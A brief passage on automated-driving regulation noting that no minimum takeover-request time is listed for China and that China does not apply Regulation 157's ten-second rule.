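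GlobalAutoRegs gives no minimum time between the takeover request and the minimum risk manoeuvre in China. China does not apply Regulation 157 either, so a driver there cannot rely on that regulation's ten seconds.
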